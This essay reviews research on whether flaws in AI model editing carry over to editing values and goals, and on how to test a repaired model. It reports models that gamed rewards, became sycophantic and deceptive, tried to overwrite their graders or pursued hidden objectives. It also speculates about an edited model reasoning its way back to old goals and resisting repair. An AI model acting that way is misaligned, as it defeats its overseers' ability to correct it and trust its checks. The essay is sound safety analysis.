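A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why it doesn't. They first showed that this narrow solution exists by training on the bad medical advice with an added penalty for any change in the model's predictions on other subjects. They measured that change by KL divergence, which Ye and colleagues also use to measure mismatch in their argument about edits. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere.

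They then compared the two solutions. For a weight change of the same size, the broad one fit the training data better. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to the weights raised its loss less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted toward the broad solution. The direction for general misalignment also had a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it an important distinction.

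This makes more concrete Ye and colleagues' point that an edit request leaves most of the model's behavior undetermined. Many weight settings fit the bad medical advice, and training tends to reach the one closest to the model's starting weights. If the model already has a general representation of a malicious or careless speaker, strengthening it takes a smaller change than learning a new rule that applies only to medical questions. Most factual edits have no such representation to strengthen. For example, no existing direction in a model makes Fernando Santos British and also updates his head of state.

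The change may also be easy to reverse. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior in a misaligned model. This is evidence that its values had not been deeply reorganized, at least in those experiments.

### Training on documents about values

Document finetuning can also target values, in which case the test is whether the model acts on a disposition that the documents only describe. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of synthetic documents about reward hacking, the practice of getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described Claude as avoiding it, but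 neither demonstrated the behavior. Models trained on the first set became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively, and in some tests tried to overwrite the code that graded them. Later training of the kind used for commercial models removed the most severe behavior but not all of it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model on documents describing 52 odd preferences that the scoring systems used in training supposedly have, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They then rewarded the model for acting on some of these preferences and found that it also acted on others that the documents had described but for which it had received no reward. The model had connected the separate descriptions with a single motive, pleasing the scoring system.

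For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI increased it. The usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them. This method differs from editing because the documents shaped the model as it learned everything else, so using it requires training a new model.

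## Whether the failures carry over to values

Some AI safety researchers hope to repair a misbehaving model by finding the mechanism or goal that causes a fault, changing it, checking the model, and repeating until the fault is gone. If value edits fail the way factual edits do, a repaired model could pass the check and still pursue the old goal in situations that nobody checked. The repair could also change behavior that was fine before.

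### The case for repairing goals

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that good enough interpretability tools, which reveal what a network computes internally, would let researchers align an AI directly. He assumed that the AI forms an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intentions. He also assumed that training gives it a general-purpose search process, which can take any goal and look for plans that achieve it. Researchers would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

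Retargeting an AI's search is attractive because one change would direct all of its plans toward the new goal, including plans for situations no researcher had thought of. A ROME edit, by contrast, changes the output for one subject.

Wentworth acknowledges that researchers would probably have to write the target in the AI's own internal vocabulary instead of picking a ready-made concept, and he guesses that "user intention" is easier to express there than "human values". They might also have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search is only partly formed. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

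In the comments on Wentworth's post, fellow alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that advanced systems will contain such a search at all. He argued that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten plans, or even a million, the result depends mostly on the process that proposed them, so a new goal for choosing among them may change little. Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to be brute force, and that its shortcuts often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. Shah came to accept that Wentworth's design was plausible, but still expected real systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training.

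Another commenter made a similar point using the chess engine Stockfish. Someone could keep its search and give it a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its rules for judging positions and its stored endgames only help it win, so it would need new ones. If an AI is built like that, changing its goal would leave in place the habits that served the old one, much as a factual edit can fail to update related facts.

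*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) gives Shah's view some support. It describes a small experiment on a transformer with about 5 million parameters that learned to play Craftax, a simple game in the style of Minecraft. The experimenters trained linear probes on the agent's internal states to predict its next achievement or the next item it would gather. Probes on the raw game observations did just as well, so the internal states gave no evidence of an explicit goal. Pushing the agent's states along the directions the probes found didn't redirect it either.

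Changing the weights worked better. The experimenters continued the agent's training with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the retrained agent. But each goal had its own set of weights, and the experimenters think these weights strengthen specific reflexes rather than redirect a general planner. They could not tell whether the method would work for arbitrary goals. They tested only one tiny agent in one game, and they note that language models may have picked up goals about almost anything from their training text.

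Retargeting the search is still the last step in Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, although most of his work goes into the theory of how minds form concepts. A commenter on the post called the idea of retargeting a search to human values nonsensical, because minds implement their values messily, all over, and changing them to something precise is "not doable with any small edit". The commenter also thought that an edited mind might later try to undo the change. Another replied that people can plan decently for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning ability is separate from goals, at least over short periods. An edit might exploit this. That is a reasonable point about planning, but a person who imagines having another goal soon stops, and the edit would have to last.

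More recent proposals focus less on changing a model's goals and more on fixing practical faults. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system in which doctors or other experts could question a model, get an explanation in their own terms and order a targeted correction. Barez cites the editing of individual facts as progress but admits that developers have few tools for fixing faults without retraining. Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the idea, hopes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* to trace problems to their causes and fix them with "surgical edits". By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward work that it can test on practical tasks. Finding a goal inside a model probably requires the kind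 of understanding that the team no longer makes its main aim, though the shift isn't an argument against repair.

Whether these failures carry over to values matters because editing facts is not enough to make a model safe. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023) illustrates this with a chatbot whose developers erase everything it knows about where poisonous mushrooms grow. If the chatbot wanted to harm people, it still could, by persuading users that foraging is safe or by relearning the missing facts from a document that a user pastes in. The paper concludes that model editing should be extended to goals.

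### The argument that the failures carry over

The argument combines the results on facts with some plain features of values.

1. Researchers fit a value edit, like a factual edit, to a finite set of prompts.
2. A perfect fit on those prompts does not settle what the model does on others.
3. A value has more consequences than a fact, and people agree less about what they are.
4. A value edit should therefore miss some situations that it ought to change, and change others that it ought to leave alone.

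It is a good argument for expecting trouble, but it doesn't predict which trouble. Each step also needs a qualification.

All the value edits tested so far in moral judgment and personality fit the description in step 1. The amount of text ranges from one sentence about shoplifting to thousands of documents, and larger, more varied sets tend to generalize further.

Retargeting moves the gap between examples and behavior from the edit to the search for the right concept. The researcher sets a goal and doesn't train any outputs, but must first find the concept, and would probably do so with examples. Suppose that a probe learns to recognize "what the user wants" from 200 conversations. If users in all 200 asked for exactly what they wanted, the probe may have found "what the user asked for" instead. The retargeted system would then go wrong whenever a user asked for something by mistake. Steven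 Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI and is sympathetic to the proposal, raised a related worry under Wentworth's post, that a concept can break down in edge cases when the AI learns new things or considers unusual plans.

### A value has no subject

ROME stores a fact about Santos under the key for his name. Honesty has no equivalent name, since a conversation about a used car and one about a tax return can both test it without sharing any important words.

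Edits therefore fail to survive rewording partly because of the method, and this failure need not carry over to values. In Ripa and Davies's experiments, LoRA training mostly avoided it.

Some simple algebra shows the difficulty of covering a value with one rank-one edit. Suppose that *n* relevant situations produce keys at right angles to one another, each of length one. The edit should act at full strength on all of them, so its row vector *a* must have an overlap of 1 with every key. The shortest such vector is the sum of the keys, and its length is √*n*. For a random key *q* of length one in *d* dimensions, the typical overlap is then

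$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a\cdot q)^2\big]} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

An edit that covers more situations overlaps more with unrelated keys, so it causes more spillover. In GPT-2 XL, where keys have 6,400 entries, the typical overlap with an unrelated key is about 0.01 for an edit that covers one situation, 0.125 for 100 situations, and 0.5 for 1,600.

The vectors that represent real situations are not all at right angles to each other. If the model already has an internal direction that is active whenever honesty is at stake, the row vector can respond to that direction alone and stay short. Whether a value edit can apply broadly without side effects therefore depends on whether the model has such a direction and whether the editor finds it.

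### When one trait brings others along

Researchers can also train a model on a whole trait without first locating where it is stored. Training on documents about reward hacking and training on a scoring system's invented preferences both took this approach. In both cases, the new disposition extended beyond the wording of the training data, which edited facts often fail to do.

Training can also change more than intended. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice, for example, has produced broad misalignment. The usual complaint about factual edits is that related answers don't change, but with traits that the model has learned to associate, too many answers may change.

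This problem is more serious when the repair doesn't match the model's own groupings. Making a careless model more careful about everything may be fairly easy, since the model probably has a general notion of a careful speaker. It should be harder to make a model cautious about drug doses without making it timid about cooking, history and everything else. The medical-advice experiments suggest this, because the narrow solution held only while a penalty kept the model's other answers from changing.

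### Disagreement about what a value requires

Cohen and colleagues could write rules for the consequences of editing a fact such as someone's mother or country, but nobody could do the same for an edit that makes a model more honest. Most people would agree that the edited model should stop inventing references. They would disagree about whether it should volunteer a grim prognosis to a patient, write a persuasive speech for a position it considers false, or help keep a surprise party secret.

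The same disagreement appears in one of the main studies of value edits, Huang and colleagues' work on BehaviorBench. They define the goal of an edit mathematically, as a model that gives the new output on inputs within the edit's scope and exactly the old output on all others. Yet they present the broad shifts in moral accuracy after a single edit as a strength of the method when the edit makes an agent benevolent, and as a danger when it makes one malicious. Both shifts are spillover by their definition, though someone who wanted a kinder model would call the benevolent one a success.

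The objection is strongest for everyday dilemmas and weak for extreme behavior. No reasonable person thinks that training a model to write insecure code should make it praise AI rule over humans, so that praise counts as spillover on any view. This is probably one reason why the evidence for excess effects is better than the evidence for missing ones. Researchers must agree on what should have changed before they can identify a missing effect, but they can recognize a shocking answer to an innocent question without any theory.

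### Reasoning toward an edit and away from it

A capable model may work out the consequences of an edit, as ROME-edited Qwen3.5 often did for facts in ordinary chat. The same could happen with values. If a model accepts that it shouldn't mislead customers, it may conclude without further training that it shouldn't draw a chart with a misleading scale.

An edited model could also reason its way back to its old values. Huang and colleagues tried to change the behavior of 20 closed commercial models by prompt. Resistance varied widely, but models trained to reason at length, including o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, strongly resisted instructions to behave badly. Newer models generally resisted more than older ones. This is reassuring when a good model receives bad instructions, but a model with a bad goal might use the same ability to resist repair.

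The comparison is loose because a weight edit contains no instruction to refuse. The newer models also had different safety training, so their resistance may not come from reasoning. For facts, the evidence on weight changes is mostly against the worry, since the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted by document finetuning usually survived further reasoning.

Edits to values may be more vulnerable than edits to facts in one respect. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* suggests that a model able to check facts might notice that its knowledge is inconsistent and try to revert the edit. It would need a reason to do so, and if the edit changed only one goal, the others could provide that reason. For example, a model that still wanted to maximize sales would have a motive to find exceptions to a new rule against exaggeration. This is speculation about systems with stable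 goals, which current models may not have.

### How strong the evidence is

The table compares each failure of factual editing with its likely counterpart for values. Strength refers only to the direct evidence on values.

| Failure for facts | Counterpart for values | Direct evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost under rewording | A new moral judgment lapses when someone describes the same act differently | ROME's new judgments carried over to 27% of reworded actions in the tests by Ripa and Davies, and LoRA's to 86% | Moderate. The gap is clear, but the main model was small and the result depends heavily on the editor |
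| Missing implications | The model expresses the new value when asked but doesn't act on it | Twelve ROME edits to "I" raised the target trait in conversation by 5 to 12 points on average. Documents about reward hacking did change conduct | Mixed. Small edits transfer weakly and large document sets transfer well |
| Spillover | The repair changes unrelated judgments or the model's general character | Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice caused broad misalignment. Single edits shifted answers to other moral scenarios in the tests by Huang and colleagues | Strong for narrow fine-tuning, which had good controls. Weak for single edits, where the models may have learned an answer format |
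| Accumulated damage | Later repairs undo earlier ones or wear down other behavior | Sixteen personality edits did slightly worse than twelve. MEMIT wrote 300 moral judgments into GPT-2 XL at once and kept 93% on the edited prompts | Weak. Neither test made a long series of repairs one after another |
| Shallow belief | The new value gives way under argument, reasoning or further training | A few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model. Ordinary assistant training removed some reward hacking but not all | Moderate for further training, weak for argument and reasoning |

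The restored model is ambiguous evidence that trained dispositions are shallow. A few hundred harmless examples removed a bad disposition that training had introduced by accident, which is the desired result. But a few hundred other examples might also remove a good disposition introduced by a repair, and later training could do this unintentionally.

Accumulation deserves more attention than its row suggests, because the repair proposal involves finding a fault, fixing it and looking for the next one. This means making sequential edits, the arrangement that damaged factual knowledge most. As an invented example, if each repair left 99% of the model's other good habits intact and the losses were independent, about 60% would remain after 50 repairs.

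### An invented repair

Imagine that an engineer edits a shopping assistant so that it stops exaggerating what products can do. All the numbers here are made up. On reworded versions of the prompts used for the repair, the assistant behaves as intended 95% of the time. On requests where it has to work out what the repair implies, such as ranking products for a customer or drafting a reply to a bad review, it behaves as intended 30% of the time. In deployment, 20% of requests resemble the repair prompts and the other 80% depend on the implications. The overall success rate is

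$$0.20\times 0.95 + 0.80\times 0.30 = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43$$

A check that used only reworded prompts would give a rate of 95%, more than double the real rate. That figure would be accurate for the work the check covered, which is a fifth of the assistant's work.

The calculation also shows where more effort would help. Perfecting the reworded prompts would raise the total by one point, to 44%, while raising success on implications from 30% to 40% would add eight points. To reach 90% overall, the assistant would need to succeed on about 89% of the requests that depend on implications. The success rate also depends on the mix of requests, so it means little without that mix. If 80% of requests were close to the repair prompts instead of 20%, the same edit would succeed 82% of the time.

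The mix is hard to know in advance because users change their habits and a developer may connect the assistant to new tools after the check. It is safer to report the two rates separately and recompute the total whenever the use changes.

### What a check after repair has to sample

Reworded versions of the repair prompts are the easiest tests to write and, in this example, the least informative. A useful check needs requests drawn from real use, in roughly their usual proportions, and many of them should never mention the value in question. For the shopping assistant, that means asking it to do its job and checking what it does, rather than asking it whether exaggeration is wrong. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* recommends testing edited models as agents in simulated environments for a similar reason. Such tests also catch cases in which a model endorses a value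 but doesn't act on it.

The developer must also decide what the repair should leave alone, preferably in writing and before making the edit. A written scope would settle whether the assistant may still use cheerful language or write advertising copy when the user asks for it. Without one, the tester can't tell spillover from success, which makes the BehaviorBench shifts hard to interpret. The sample should include other traits, such as helpfulness and willingness to refuse, and situations that resemble the repaired fault but in which the old behavior was right. Nobody can list every trait in advance, so the sample should also include some open questions unrelated to the repair, like those that exposed the models trained on insecure code.

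Detecting rare failures takes large samples. If a tester sees no failures in 300 independent replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For an assistant that handles a million requests a day, that is up to 10,000 failures daily. Even a large random sample may miss a fault that appears only after a particular phrase, as in the model that Betley and colleagues trained to misbehave on a trigger. Testers therefore also have to search deliberately for conditions that bring the old behavior back, including arguments against the new value, long reasoning and further training.

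Finally, a test becomes less reliable as a team uses it to check more repairs. If each failed repair has a 10% chance of passing a given check by luck, a team that tries ten of them has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass, and if it stops there, it will deploy that one. Reusing the same prompts makes this worse, because each new repair tends to fit the prompts that exposed the last failure. Each round needs new prompts, written by people who haven't seen the ones used for the repair, along with the tests for all earlier repairs.
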